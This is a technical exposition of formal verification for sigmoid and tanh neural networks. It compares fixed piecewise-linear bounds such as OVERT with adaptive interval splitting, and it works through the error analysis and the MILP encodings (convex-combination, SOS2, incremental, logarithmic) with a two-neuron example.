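# Fixed piecewise-linear bounds versus adaptive interval splitting for verifying sigmoid and tanh networks

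## Verifying networks with sigmoid and tanh activations

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, such as every combination of sensor readings within certain limits, whereas testing can only try finitely many. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives two examples: a factory robot that must not exceed a speed limit, and a collision-avoidance network that should turn an aircraft right whenever an intruder approaches from the left.

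A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and passes the result through a function of one variable, the activation function. The number that enters this function is the neuron's pre-activation, written z here. Two common activation functions are the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

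tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z))

The sigmoid and tanh functions are both S-shaped and always increasing. The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 and tanh from −1 to 1, and since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, tanh is a rescaled and shifted sigmoid. Both are smooth, meaning they have no kinks. Most verification research has dealt with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero.

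In its simplest form, the verification problem consists of a network f, an input set X and a threshold c. The verifier must prove that f(x) < c for every x in X or find a counterexample, an x in X with f(x) ≥ c. Many other questions reduce to this one. For instance, to verify that small changes to an image cannot alter its classification, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, check whether the smallest margin between the score of the correct class and the score of any other class stays positive when every pixel may change by at most ε.

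The field's annual competition poses its problems in the same way and adds a time limit to each. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers check a proposed counterexample by running its input through the network. The input must satisfy the constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraint by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise another tool that claimed a proof.

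### A network with two neurons

A very small network is enough to show where the difficulty lies. It has one input x and two tanh neurons, with pre-activations z₁ = 2x and z₂ = x. Its output is the difference of the two activations, a₁ = tanh(z₁) and a₂ = tanh(z₂):

f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x), for x in [−2, 2]

The property to prove is that f(x) stays below 0.35.

For a function this simple, calculus gives the answer. Write t = tanh(x). The double-angle formula tanh(2x) = 2t/(1 + t²) turns the output into

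f = 2t/(1 + t²) − t = t(1 − t²)/(1 + t²),

and the derivative of this expression with respect to t is

(1 − 4t² − t⁴)/(1 + t²)².

The derivative is zero when t⁴ + 4t² − 1 = 0, which gives t² = √5 − 2 ≈ 0.2361 and t ≈ ±0.4859. Because tanh is increasing, each value of t corresponds to exactly one x. The positive root corresponds to x = ½ ln((1 + t)/(1 − t)) ≈ 0.53, where the output is 0.4859 × 0.6180 ≈ 0.3003. The output is about 0.035 at x = 2, the right end of the input range, and about −0.035 at the left end. The true maximum is therefore about 0.3003, and the property holds with a margin of about 0.05.

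No such derivation is available for a network with thousands of neurons, so a verifier has to work with bounds. In the small network, comparing an upper bound with 0.3003 shows how loose it is, and any upper bound below 0.35 proves the property.

### Pre-activation intervals and relaxations

Nearly every verifier begins by finding a guaranteed range [l, u] for each neuron's pre-activation, called the pre-activation interval. The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which carries ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Albarghouthi gives the two rules that a feedforward network needs. For a weighted sum Σ cᵢxᵢ with each xᵢ in [lᵢ, uᵢ], the lower end is Σ min(cᵢlᵢ, cᵢuᵢ) and the upper end is Σ max(cᵢlᵢ, cᵢuᵢ). The min and max are needed because a negative weight swaps the ends of an interval. For an increasing activation function, the rule is to apply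 the function to both ends.

In the two-neuron network, x in [−2, 2] gives the pre-activation intervals [−4, 4] for z₁ and [−2, 2] for z₂. Applying tanh to the endpoints gives [−0.9993, 0.9993] and [−0.9640, 0.9640]. Subtracting the second range from the first gives an output range of about [−1.963, 1.963]. This range is correct but too wide to verify the property, since its upper end is more than six times the true maximum.

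The two pre-activation intervals are exact, so the looseness comes entirely from the last step. The subtraction pairs the largest value of a₁, at x = 2, with the smallest value of a₂, at x = −2, and no single input produces both. Albarghouthi's book gives a more extreme example, a network that adds x and −x. Its output is always 0, yet for x in [0, 1] interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1]. In deeper networks the same loss also widens the pre-activation intervals of later layers, so Shi and colleagues compute those intervals more carefully, treating each intermediate layer as if it were the output and bounding it with linear functions of the input.

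To do better, a verifier has to keep some of the connection between z and a. It replaces the equation a = tanh(z) with a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that every pair (z, tanh(z)) satisfies, usually along with many other pairs. For the sigmoid, Albarghouthi splits the input axis at −1, 0 and 1 and allows any output between 0.5 and 0.73 when z is between 0 and 1. Straight lines above and below the curve usually fit much more closely than such boxes because they follow its slope.

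Every behaviour of the network satisfies the relaxed constraints, so if no point that satisfies them violates the property, the network does not violate it either. A verifier that reasons this way is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved. However, the relaxed model may contain a violation that does not exist in the real network, called a spurious counterexample. Interval arithmetic produces one in the two-neuron network. At x = 0, the ranges allow a₁ = 0.9993 together with a₂ = −0.9640, for an output of 1.963, while the real output is 0.

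Running the input through the real network shows that the counterexample is spurious, but it does not prove the property, because some other input might still violate it. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) therefore treats the outcome of a failed relaxed proof as unknown.

Papers define "sound" and "complete" slightly differently. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) calls an algorithm sound only if both its proofs and its counterexamples are correct, and complete if it terminates on every query. A relaxation by itself guarantees only that proofs are correct, which is the more important of the two for safety.

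### Exact for ReLU, never exact for tanh

A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, with some of the variables restricted to integers. A variable that can only be 0 or 1 lets linear constraints express an either-or, and a ReLU is an either-or: the output is 0 or it equals the input. For a pre-activation interval with l < 0 < u, one binary variable δ and four inequalities are enough:

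a ≥ z, a ≥ 0, a ≤ u·δ, a ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the third inequality becomes a ≤ 0, which together with a ≥ 0 gives a = 0, and a ≥ z then gives z ≤ 0. If δ = 1, the fourth inequality becomes a ≤ z, which together with a ≥ z gives a = z, and a ≥ 0 then gives z ≥ 0. These are the two pieces of the ReLU. The encoding appears in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, by Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, and *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves the equivalence in both directions. The proof extends neuron by neuron to a whole ReLU network if every interval [l, u] is valid. If an interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the neuron is linear there and needs no binary variable.

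Solvers handle the binary variables by branch-and-bound, which splits a problem into subproblems and discards those settled by their computed bounds. The solver first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1. The result is a linear program that is much easier to solve and whose maximum is at least as high as the true maximum. On the interval [−2, 2], for example, the relaxed constraints allow a ReLU with input 0 to have any output up to 1. If the resulting bound on the network's output is below the threshold, the proof is finished. Otherwise the solver picks a binary variable, creates one subproblem with δ = 0 and another with δ = 1, and bounds each separately. In the worst case, n undecided neurons lead to 2ⁿ subproblems. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) reports that a few hundred such neurons generally keep even strong commercial solvers from reaching accurate bounds.

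An exact encoding can also give weak bounds when its constraints are relaxed. Anderson and colleagues consider a ReLU whose pre-activation is x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, with both inputs in [0, 1]. At the point (1, 0), its output is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow 0.25. The tightest possible convex relaxation would allow only 0.

Those four inequalities encode ReLU exactly, but no MILP with finitely many binary variables can do the same for tanh. Suppose one did describe the curve a = tanh(z) exactly. Fixing its binaries leaves only linear constraints, and the pairs (z, a) that satisfy them form a convex set with straight edges. There are finitely many ways to fix the binaries, so the MILP describes a finite union of such sets; *Mixed-integer convex representability* (2016) gives the general form of this fact for bounded integer variables. Each set would have to lie inside the curve. A convex set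 inside the graph of a function is either a point or a straight segment, and the graph of tanh contains no straight segment, so the MILP would describe only finitely many points, not the whole curve. A sound MILP for tanh must therefore admit some pairs (z, a) that the real neuron never produces, and adding pieces can reduce this excess but not remove it.

Verification is also known to be solvable in principle for ReLU networks, where it is NP-complete and so hard in the worst case, but not for sigmoid and tanh networks. Isac and colleagues consider networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. They prove that an algorithm can decide every verification query for these networks if and only if Tarski's exponential function problem has a positive answer. That problem, open since the 1950s, asks whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers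 built from addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. *Verisig* (2018) shows that reachability for sigmoid networks, the question of which outputs a network can produce, is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. It is also decidable without the conjecture if one loosens every constraint by a small tolerance.

A relaxation that is close enough to the curves can still prove a property that holds with some margin, such as the bound of 0.35 in the two-neuron network. Verification may fail when the true maximum equals the threshold, or is so close to it that no computationally feasible relaxation can separate the two.

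### Two ways to get closer to the curve

One strategy uses a fixed partition, a set of breakpoints that the verifier chooses before the solver starts and does not change while it runs. The verifier places breakpoints on each activation's pre-activation interval and computes two piecewise-linear bounds, one never below the curve and one never above it. It then encodes both bounds in a MILP for the solver, with binary variables or a related device to select the piece. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, apply this construction to the sines, exponentials and other smooth functions in the equations of motion of a system that a ReLU network controls. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, use one piecewise-linear function per activation plus a bounded error, and decide in advance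 how many pieces each neuron receives. For the two-neuron network, the verifier would place breakpoints on [−4, 4] and [−2, 2], and the solver would find the largest value of a₁ − a₂ that the bounds allow.

The other strategy starts with a coarse approximation, one line above and one line below each activation over its whole pre-activation interval, and computes a bound on the output. If that bound is too weak, the verifier chooses one neuron and a point p inside its interval, and splits the problem into a case with z in [l, p] and a case with z in [p, u]. Each case gets tighter lines for that neuron and its own bound on the output. The verifier sets aside the cases whose bound proves the property and keeps splitting the rest until none remain or time runs out. Shi and colleagues built this adaptive splitting into GenBaB, a framework that handles sigmoid and tanh among many other functions.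 A ReLU needs only one split, at zero, because it is linear on each side. A tanh neuron is still curved on both sides of any split, so the verifier may split it several times, at different points in different branches. GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that took first place in the 2026 competition. In their description for Ladner and colleagues, the tool's developers say they also use a mixed-integer formulation on smaller networks.

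## Building piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds

Whether a straight piece stays above or below an activation's curve depends on which way the curve bends. The second derivatives of the two activations are

tanh″(z) = −2 tanh(z) · (1 − tanh²(z))

σ″(z) = σ(z) · (1 − σ(z)) · (1 − 2σ(z))

The second derivatives of sigmoid and tanh are positive for z < 0 and negative for z > 0, so each curve is convex (bends upward) to the left of 0 and concave (bends downward) to the right, with an inflection point at 0.

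A secant is the line through two points of a curve. Between those points, it lies above the curve if the curve is convex and below it if the curve is concave. Tangents lie on the opposite side in each case. Tanh is convex to the left of 0 and concave to the right, so an upper bound can use secants on the left and tangents on the right, and a lower bound can use the reverse. Neither rule covers a piece that crosses 0, so the usual construction puts a breakpoint there whenever the pre-activation interval contains 0.

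Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), an upper bound U for tanh on an interval symmetric about zero gives the lower bound −U(−z). Since σ(z) = ½ + ½ tanh(z/2), U also gives the upper bound ½ + ½ U(z/2) for the sigmoid, which holds on an interval twice as wide and has gaps half as large. Most of what follows therefore uses tanh.

### Breakpoints that minimise the area

Any secants and tangents of the right kind give a valid bound, but its tightness depends heavily on where they are placed. OVERT fixes the number of pieces in each convex or concave region and searches for the breakpoints that minimise the area between the bound and the curve. Let φ be the activation and p₀ < p₁ < … < pₙ the breakpoints of one region, where p₀ and pₙ are its ends.

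For secants, the breakpoints lie on the curve, and the condition that Sidrane and colleagues derive for each inner breakpoint is

φ′(pᵢ) = (φ(pᵢ₊₁) − φ(pᵢ₋₁)) / (pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₋₁)

The slope of the curve at a breakpoint pᵢ must equal the slope of the line joining its two neighbouring breakpoints. This condition follows from writing the area under the bound as a sum of trapezoids and setting the derivative to zero, but it also has a geometric explanation. If the two neighbours are fixed, adding pᵢ replaces the long secant between them with two shorter ones and removes a triangle from the gap between the curve and the bound. The triangle is largest when pᵢ is the point on the curve farthest from the long secant, where the curve's tangent is parallel to that secant.

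A lower bound of tanh on [0, π/2] made of two secants has one free breakpoint p. The condition becomes 1 − tanh²(p) = tanh(π/2)/(π/2) ≈ 0.584, so tanh(p) ≈ 0.645 and p ≈ 0.767.

Tangent bounds require choosing where each tangent touches the curve and where one piece ends and the next begins. On a fixed piece, the best tangent touches the curve at the midpoint. The area under a straight line over an interval is the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint, so minimising the area between the line and a concave curve below it means making the line as low as possible at the midpoint. The tangent at the midpoint touches the curve there, whereas a tangent at any other point of a strictly concave curve passes above the curve at the midpoint and so encloses more area.

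With midpoint tangents, the area under the whole bound is the sum of φ(mᵢ)(pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁), where mᵢ is the midpoint of piece i. Setting the derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero gives

φ(mᵢ) + φ′(mᵢ)(pᵢ − mᵢ) = φ(mᵢ₊₁) + φ′(mᵢ₊₁)(pᵢ − mᵢ₊₁)

The left side of the equation is the height at pᵢ of the tangent used to the left of pᵢ, and the right side is the height at pᵢ of the tangent used to its right. The best breakpoints are therefore where neighbouring midpoint tangents cross, so the bound has no jumps inside the region. Each midpoint depends on the breakpoints around it, so OVERT solves all these equations together numerically.

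Sidrane and colleagues report that solutions of both sets of equations appeared to be minima in practice, but they do not prove it. If a solution were not a minimum, the bound would be looser but still sound, because every secant or tangent of the right kind is a valid bound wherever its breakpoints fall. If the numerical solver stops early, two neighbouring tangents may have different heights at the breakpoint between them. For an upper bound, OVERT then redraws both pieces through the higher point, which can only move them away from the curve.

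### Joining the regions

Midpoint tangents make the bound discontinuous at the inflection point. Suppose the upper bound on [0, π/2] consists of midpoint tangents on two equal halves. At z = 0 the first tangent has height 0.036, while the secant from the left ends on the curve, at height 0. OVERT writes each bound as a single formula made of maxima and minima, which requires a continuous function, so it makes every bound meet the curve at both ends of each region. Secants already do this. For tangents, OVERT moves the first and last points of contact from the midpoints of their pieces to the ends of the region, and only the pieces in between keep their midpoint tangents.

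With two pieces per region, no midpoint tangent remains. On [0, π/2], the first tangent touches tanh at 0 and is the line y = z. The second touches at π/2, where the curve has height 0.917 and slope 0.159. The two lines cross at z ≈ 0.794, at a height of 0.794. Together with the secant breakpoint at 0.767 and the symmetry of tanh, this gives the complete bound that Sidrane and colleagues print for [−π/2, π/2], as pairs of position and height:

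| Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| (−1.571, −0.917) | (−1.571, −0.917) |
| (−0.767, −0.645) | (−0.794, −0.794) |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0.794, 0.794) | (0.767, 0.645) |
| (1.571, 0.917) | (1.571, 0.917) |

Straight lines join the points in each column. To turn a column into one formula, OVERT gives each breakpoint a hat function,

βᵢ(z) = max(0, min((z − pᵢ₋₁)/(pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁), (pᵢ₊₁ − z)/(pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ))),

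which equals 1 at pᵢ and falls to 0 at the neighbouring breakpoints. (The two end points have half a hat each.) The bound is the sum of the hats, each multiplied by the height at its breakpoint.

Requiring continuity loosens the bounds in this example. On the concave side, the secants of the lower bound stay within 0.044 of the curve, but the tangents of the upper bound are 0.133 above it where they cross. Midpoint tangents on two equal halves would have kept the gap to 0.056. The loosening is smaller in a region with many pieces, because only the first and last tangents move.

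Rounding errors can also push a bound that touches the curve to the wrong side of it. OVERT therefore raises every point of the upper bound by a small amount ε and lowers every point of the lower bound by the same amount. In Sidrane and colleagues' sine bounds for a pendulum, ε is 0.01. Their printed tanh bound has no shift, and its upper bound ends at 0.917, slightly below tanh(π/2) ≈ 0.91715. Any ε larger than the rounding errors would fix this, but it widens the gap between the bounds by 2ε everywhere.

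### How many pieces a given error requires

The local error is the largest gap between an activation φ and its piecewise-linear substitute. It depends on the width of the pieces and on how sharply the curve bends. Let a piece run from p to q = p + h, and let M be the largest value of |φ″| on that piece.

Start with the secant. The difference d(z) between the curve and its secant is zero at both ends. Fix a point z between them and choose the constant K for which d(w) − K(w − p)(w − q), as a function of w, is also zero at w = z. This function now has three zeros, so its second derivative vanishes somewhere between p and q. The secant is straight and contributes nothing to the second derivative, which leaves φ″ = 2K at that point. Therefore

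|d(z)| ≤ ½M(z − p)(q − z) ≤ Mh²/8,

since (z − p)(q − z) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4.

For a tangent at the midpoint m, Taylor's theorem bounds the gap by ½M(z − m)². The farthest point of the piece is h/2 away, which again gives Mh²/8. If the tangent touches at one end of the piece instead, the farthest point is h away and the gap can be as large as Mh²/2, four times the midpoint bound, which is why OVERT's end pieces are so loose.

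For tanh, |φ″| = 2|t|(1 − t²), where t = tanh(z). Its maximum is 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.770, at t = ±1/√3, or z ≈ ±0.66. The sigmoid equals (1 + tanh(z/2))/2, so its maximum |φ″| is one eighth of this, about 0.096, at z ≈ ±1.32.

Now fix a local error e. Equal pieces may be as wide as h = √(8e/M), so an interval of length L needs about

L · √(M/(8e))

of them. The number of pieces grows as one over the square root of the error. Halving the error takes about 1.4 times as many pieces, and reducing it a hundredfold takes ten times as many.

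For tanh on [−3, 3] with a local error limit of 0.01, each piece can be at most √(0.08/0.770) ≈ 0.322 wide. Since 6/0.322 ≈ 18.6, 19 equal pieces are enough. With 18, the error is about 0.0101, slightly too large. But the middle piece of the 19 crosses the inflection point at 0, and a secant there is neither an upper nor a lower bound. One-sided bounds with equal pieces therefore need 20 pieces, ten on each side of 0. The sigmoid is much flatter, so 7 equal pieces keep the error within 0.01 on the same interval, or 8 with a breakpoint at 0.

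Equal-width pieces require more pieces than necessary because M reflects only the sharpest bend. Near z = 3, the second derivative of tanh has a magnitude of about 0.02, a fortieth of its maximum, so a piece there could be several times as wide. If each piece is as wide as the local curvature allows, the number of pieces is approximately the integral of √(|φ″(z)|/(8e)) over the interval. For tanh on [−3, 3], the integral of √|φ″| is about 3.108, and dividing by √0.08 gives about 11 pieces.

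We can check this estimate by laying secants end to end from 0 to the right, extending each until its largest gap from the curve reaches 0.01. The breakpoints fall at about 0.44, 0.77, 1.11, 1.54 and 2.21, and a sixth piece easily covers the rest up to 3. The left half mirrors this, for a total of 12. The two pieces that meet at 0 lie on the same line, so an approximation that may cross the curve can count them as one, which gives the estimated 11. A one-sided bound has to treat the halves differently and uses six pieces in each. OVERT's rule that tangents must touch at the ends of a region adds about one piece on the tangent side.

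The difference between equal-width and optimally placed pieces is larger on wide pre-activation intervals. In the two-neuron network of the previous section, the first neuron has the interval [−4, 4], which would need 26 equal-width pieces with a breakpoint at 0. Optimal placement still needs only 12, because the sixth piece on each side can extend to 4 with a gap below 0.009. One more piece on each side covers any wider interval, since tanh is almost flat beyond 4.

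The same pattern appears for other functions. *On the Algebraic Complexity of Optimal Polynomial Approximation Constants* (2026) approximates √(1 + t²) on [0, 1], choosing breakpoints that equalise the errors of the pieces. With four linear pieces, the breakpoints fall at about 0.21, 0.44 and 0.69, closer together near 0, where the curve bends most. Each doubling of the number of pieces adds about two binary digits of accuracy, matching the fourfold reduction in error that the formula predicts. Computing good breakpoints takes time, though. *Error Bounds for Compositions of Piecewise Affine Approximations* (2024) compares calculating breakpoints from a closed-form error bound with a significantly slower method that reaches the same tolerance with fewer breakpoints. For a standard activation like tanh, the extra time hardly matters, since one calculation can be reused for every neuron with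 the same interval.

### Smallest area or smallest worst error

OVERT places its breakpoints to minimise the area between the curve and the bound, whereas the counts above come from limiting the largest gap. On a short piece of width h, the area between a curve and its secant is about |φ″|h³/12, and the largest gap is about |φ″|h²/8. Minimising the total area therefore makes the density of breakpoints proportional to the cube root of |φ″|, while minimising the largest gap makes it proportional to the square root, which puts more of the pieces where the curve bends sharply. For tanh on [−3, 3] with many pieces, area-minimising breakpoints leave a largest gap about a third larger than the smallest possible with the same number. With only a few pieces, the two placements may nearly agree. In the two-secant bound on [0, π/2], for example, the gaps of the two pieces are 0.0436 and 0.0431.

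Schwartz and colleagues minimise the worst gap for a given number of pieces using dynamic programming, which builds the solution of a large problem from stored solutions of smaller ones. They credit the algorithm to Richard Bellman, who published it in 1961. Bellman and Kotkin applied the technique to any continuous function on an interval in *On the Approximation of Curves by Line Segments Using Dynamic Programming — II* (1962).

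The algorithm works on a grid of points numbered 0 to J. Let E(i, j) be the largest gap between the curve and the secant from grid point i to grid point j. Let W(i, k) be the smallest worst gap that at most k pieces can achieve from grid point i to the right end. With one piece there is no choice, so W(i, 1) = E(i, J). With more pieces,

W(i, k) = min over j > i of max(E(i, j), W(j, k − 1)),

where W(J, k − 1) is 0 because nothing remains to cover. The formula tries every possible end j for the first piece. For each one, the worst gap is either the gap of that piece or the worst gap of the best arrangement to its right, whichever is larger. The best arrangement to the right of j does not depend on what happened to the left of it, so the algorithm computes it once and reuses it. W(0, k) is the answer, and retracing the choices of j gives the breakpoints.

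Schwartz and colleagues report a running time on the order of J³k. A single run for the largest number of pieces k of interest also gives the lowest error for every smaller number. They store these errors in a table for each neuron and use the tables to decide how to divide a limited number of pieces among neurons.

The algorithm measures gaps only at grid points, so the true worst gap may be slightly larger. Schwartz and colleagues derive a correction but omit it from their experiments, which use 1,000 grid points per activation, because it was negligible in the cases they inspected. A sound verifier must still include it. The correction would be tiny for tanh, because the secant error formula also applies between neighbouring grid points and, with about 1,000 points on [−3, 3], gives at most 0.770 × 0.006²/8, or about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶.

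A verifier can also fix the permitted error and minimise the number of pieces. *On the Minimum Number of Linear Pieces Required to Approximate Nonlinear Functions* (Duguet, Ngueveu and Lamothe, 2026) studies this as the corridor fitting problem, which is to find a piecewise-linear function with as few pieces as possible that stays between a given lower function and upper function. Each piece makes the MILP larger, and larger MILPs tend to take longer to solve. Exact algorithms exist for functions of one variable, but only in special cases for functions of two. LinA, the fastest one-variable algorithm the paper describes, uses a quick interval-halving search where the corridor's edges are purely convex or concave, and a slower fitting method near inflection points, of which tanh and the sigmoid each have only one. *Optimal breakpoint selection method for piecewise linear approximation* (Liu,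 2024) uses a simpler method for curves that are entirely convex or entirely concave, repeatedly adjusting each breakpoint according to the positions of its neighbours.

The ultimate aim is to minimise the looseness of the bound on the network's output, not the area or the worst gap. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, give some evidence of how much this matters, although they use a single line above and a single line below each activation. They note that most verifiers choose these lines to minimise the area between them. On image classifiers with six layers of 500 neurons, their own area-minimising lines verified 29 of 100 test images for a sigmoid network and 16 for a tanh network. Adjusting the slopes to tighten the output bound directly raised these numbers to 33 and 21, but it also raised the total running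 time for each network from about 200 seconds to about 5,000. With more pieces the local gaps shrink, so the choice of criterion should matter less, but the experiment does not test that.

### One approximation with an error band

OVERT computes two functions per activation. Schwartz and colleagues compute one, a continuous piecewise-linear approximation φ̂ whose breakpoints lie on the curve, and add a bounded error:

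a = φ̂(z) + r, with −e ≤ r ≤ e

Here e is the local error from Bellman's algorithm, and r may take any value in the band. This form does not require knowing where the activation is convex or concave. That helps with the learned activation functions in the experiments, because training can give every neuron a different curve with several inflection points. The form also describes the looseness at a neuron with a single number and gives the solver one piecewise-linear function per neuron instead of two.

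A band of constant height around the secants is a looser relaxation than separate upper and lower bounds. Consider a piece of width h on which |φ″| has the constant value M, and let s be the distance from the midpoint. The secant is ½M(h²/4 − s²) away from the curve on one side, and the midpoint tangent is ½Ms² away on the other, so the two bounds are Mh²/8 apart at every point. A band around the same secant has to extend Mh²/8 in both directions, which makes it twice as tall. Half of it is useless, because a curve that bends only one way stays on one side of its secant. The band also has the same height along the whole interval. If the pieces are equal in width, the sharpest bend of tanh determines its height even at z = 3, where separate bounds would be almost exact.

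Most of this loss is avoidable. Moving a piece halfway toward the curve centres it, which cuts the largest gap to Mh²/16 and makes the band as narrow as the space between separate bounds. The breakpoints can then no longer lie on the curve. *A Refined Algorithm for Curve Fitting by Segmented Straight Lines* (2018) gives a dynamic program that also chooses the heights at the breakpoints, but it minimises the squared error, so a verifier would still have to compute the largest gap afterwards.

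An upper bound with error e must stay in the corridor between φ and φ + e. Shifting this corridor down by e/2 gives the corridor from φ − e/2 to φ + e/2, so an upper bound within 0.01 of the curve is exactly as hard to construct as an approximation that may miss by 0.005 in either direction. If a band of ±0.01 is acceptable and the pieces need not touch the curve at their ends, tanh on [−3, 3] takes about 8 pieces instead of 11.

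An approximation can also be turned into separate upper and lower bounds. Kern and colleagues first fit a piecewise-linear function with no guarantee. Then, for each piece with slope γ, they compute the largest value of φ(z) − γz on that piece and use it as the intercept, which places the line just high enough to stay on or above the curve. The smallest value gives the lower bound. For tanh, the largest and smallest values can occur only at the ends of the piece or where the curve has slope γ, that is, where tanh(z) = ±√(1 − γ). For the sigmoid, the corresponding points satisfy σ(z) = ½ ± √(¼ − γ). A few evaluations are therefore enough to bound the curve on each piece, even one that crosses the inflection point. For activations without such formulas, Kern and colleagues bound the intercept with a search that needs only a limit on how steep the function can be.

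Each piece moves by its own amount, so the bounds may jump at breakpoints. They remain valid because validity depends only on the height at each point, but OVERt's hat functions cannot represent these jumps. The advantage is that both bounds keep the breakpoints of the original approximation, whereas OVERT's upper and lower bounds have different breakpoints. On the concave side of the tanh example, OVERT's lower bound changes slope at 0.767 and its upper bound at 0.794.

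## Encoding the bounds with binary and SOS2 variables

If an upper and a lower bound share their breakpoints, one set of variables can select the piece for both. Let p₀ < p₁ < … < pₖ be the shared breakpoints, with p₀ = l and pₖ = u, and let Uᵢ and Lᵢ be the heights of the upper and lower bounds at pᵢ. If the breakpoints differ, the verifier can merge the two lists, but this adds pieces. For example, OVERT's tanh bounds on [−π/2, π/2] have four pieces each before merging and six after.

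An encoding must use linear constraints and integer variables to require that a lies between the two bounds on whichever piece contains z. The standard encodings come from operations research. Vielma, Ahmed and Nemhauser (2010) reviewed and compared them in *Mixed-Integer Models for Nonseparable Piecewise Linear Optimization*.

The second neuron of the two-neuron network, a = tanh(z) on [−2, 2], can serve as an example. With breakpoints at the whole numbers it has k = 4 pieces, and these heights give valid bounds:

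| Breakpoint | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | −0.964 | −0.761 | 0.082 | 0.844 | 1.008 |
| Lower bound | −1.008 | −0.844 | −0.082 | 0.761 | 0.964 |

### Weights on the breakpoints

The convex-combination form gives each breakpoint a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and writes z as a weighted average of the breakpoints. The same weights then bound the output:

z = Σ λᵢpᵢ, Σ λᵢ = 1

Σ λᵢLᵢ ≤ a ≤ Σ λᵢUᵢ

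For z = 0.25, a weight of 0.75 on the breakpoint 0 and 0.25 on the breakpoint 1 confines a to about [0.129, 0.273], which contains the true value, 0.245. However, weights of 0.25 on −2 and 0.75 on 1 also give z = 0.25, and they allow a to reach 0.392. The form must therefore also require that at most two weights are nonzero and that they belong to neighbouring breakpoints. This is the SOS2 condition (special ordered set of type 2), which Huchette and Vielma (2017), in *Nonconvex piecewise linear functions*, trace to a 1970 paper by Beale and Tomlin.

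A solver can enforce the SOS2 condition in its search, without any binary variables. *Merits of the Incremental Method for modeling Piecewise Linear functions* (2018) reserves the name "SOS2 model" for this version and "convex combination model" for the one that uses binaries. The binary version has one variable yⱼ for each piece j, the piece from pⱼ₋₁ to pⱼ:

Σ yⱼ = 1, λ₀ ≤ y₁, λᵢ ≤ yᵢ + yᵢ₊₁ for 0 < i < k, λₖ ≤ yₖ

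Exactly one yⱼ equals 1, and only the two breakpoints at the ends of that piece may then have positive weight.

### Multiple choice and incremental forms

The multiple-choice form replaces the weights with a separate copy of the input for each piece. Suppose the upper bound on piece j is the line sⱼz + cⱼ. The constraints are

z = Σ zⱼ, Σ yⱼ = 1, pⱼ₋₁yⱼ ≤ zⱼ ≤ pⱼyⱼ

a ≤ Σ (sⱼzⱼ + cⱼyⱼ)

and a matching inequality for the lower bound. If yⱼ = 0, then zⱼ must be 0 and piece j contributes nothing to any of the sums. The selected piece has zⱼ = z, so the last line becomes a ≤ sⱼz + cⱼ. Each piece has its own line, and neighbouring lines need not meet. This form can therefore encode the bounds that Kern and colleagues construct, which may jump at breakpoints.

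The incremental form fills the pieces from left to right. Each piece has a variable δⱼ between 0 and 1 for the fraction filled, and each inner breakpoint has a binary yⱼ:

z = p₀ + Σ δⱼ(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁)

L₀ + Σ δⱼ(Lⱼ − Lⱼ₋₁) ≤ a ≤ U₀ + Σ δⱼ(Uⱼ − Uⱼ₋₁)

δⱼ₊₁ ≤ yⱼ ≤ δⱼ for j = 1, …, k − 1

The last line requires each piece to be full before the next one starts to fill. If δⱼ₊₁ is positive, the binary yⱼ must be 1, which forces δⱼ = 1. In the example, z = 0.25 gives δ = (1, 1, 0.25, 0).

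### The logarithmic form

One binary per piece is more than necessary, because r binaries have 2ʳ combinations of values. The logarithmic form keeps the weights λᵢ but uses only r = ⌈log₂ k⌉ binaries, and gives each piece its own code of r bits. For four pieces the codes can be 00, 10, 11 and 01. In the numbering used here, the constraints that Huchette and Vielma write out for this case are

λ₂ ≤ y₁, λ₀ + λ₄ ≤ 1 − y₁

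λ₃ + λ₄ ≤ y₂, λ₀ + λ₁ ≤ 1 − y₂

For example, setting y₁ = y₂ = 1 forces λ₀, λ₁ and λ₄ to zero. This leaves only the breakpoints p₂ and p₃, the ends of the third piece, whose code is 11.

The general rule has two inequalities per bit. For bit s, take the breakpoints whose neighbouring pieces both have a 1 in that position. Their weights may sum to at most yₛ. The weights of breakpoints whose neighbouring pieces both have a 0 there may sum to at most 1 − yₛ. (An end breakpoint has only one neighbouring piece, which counts as both.)

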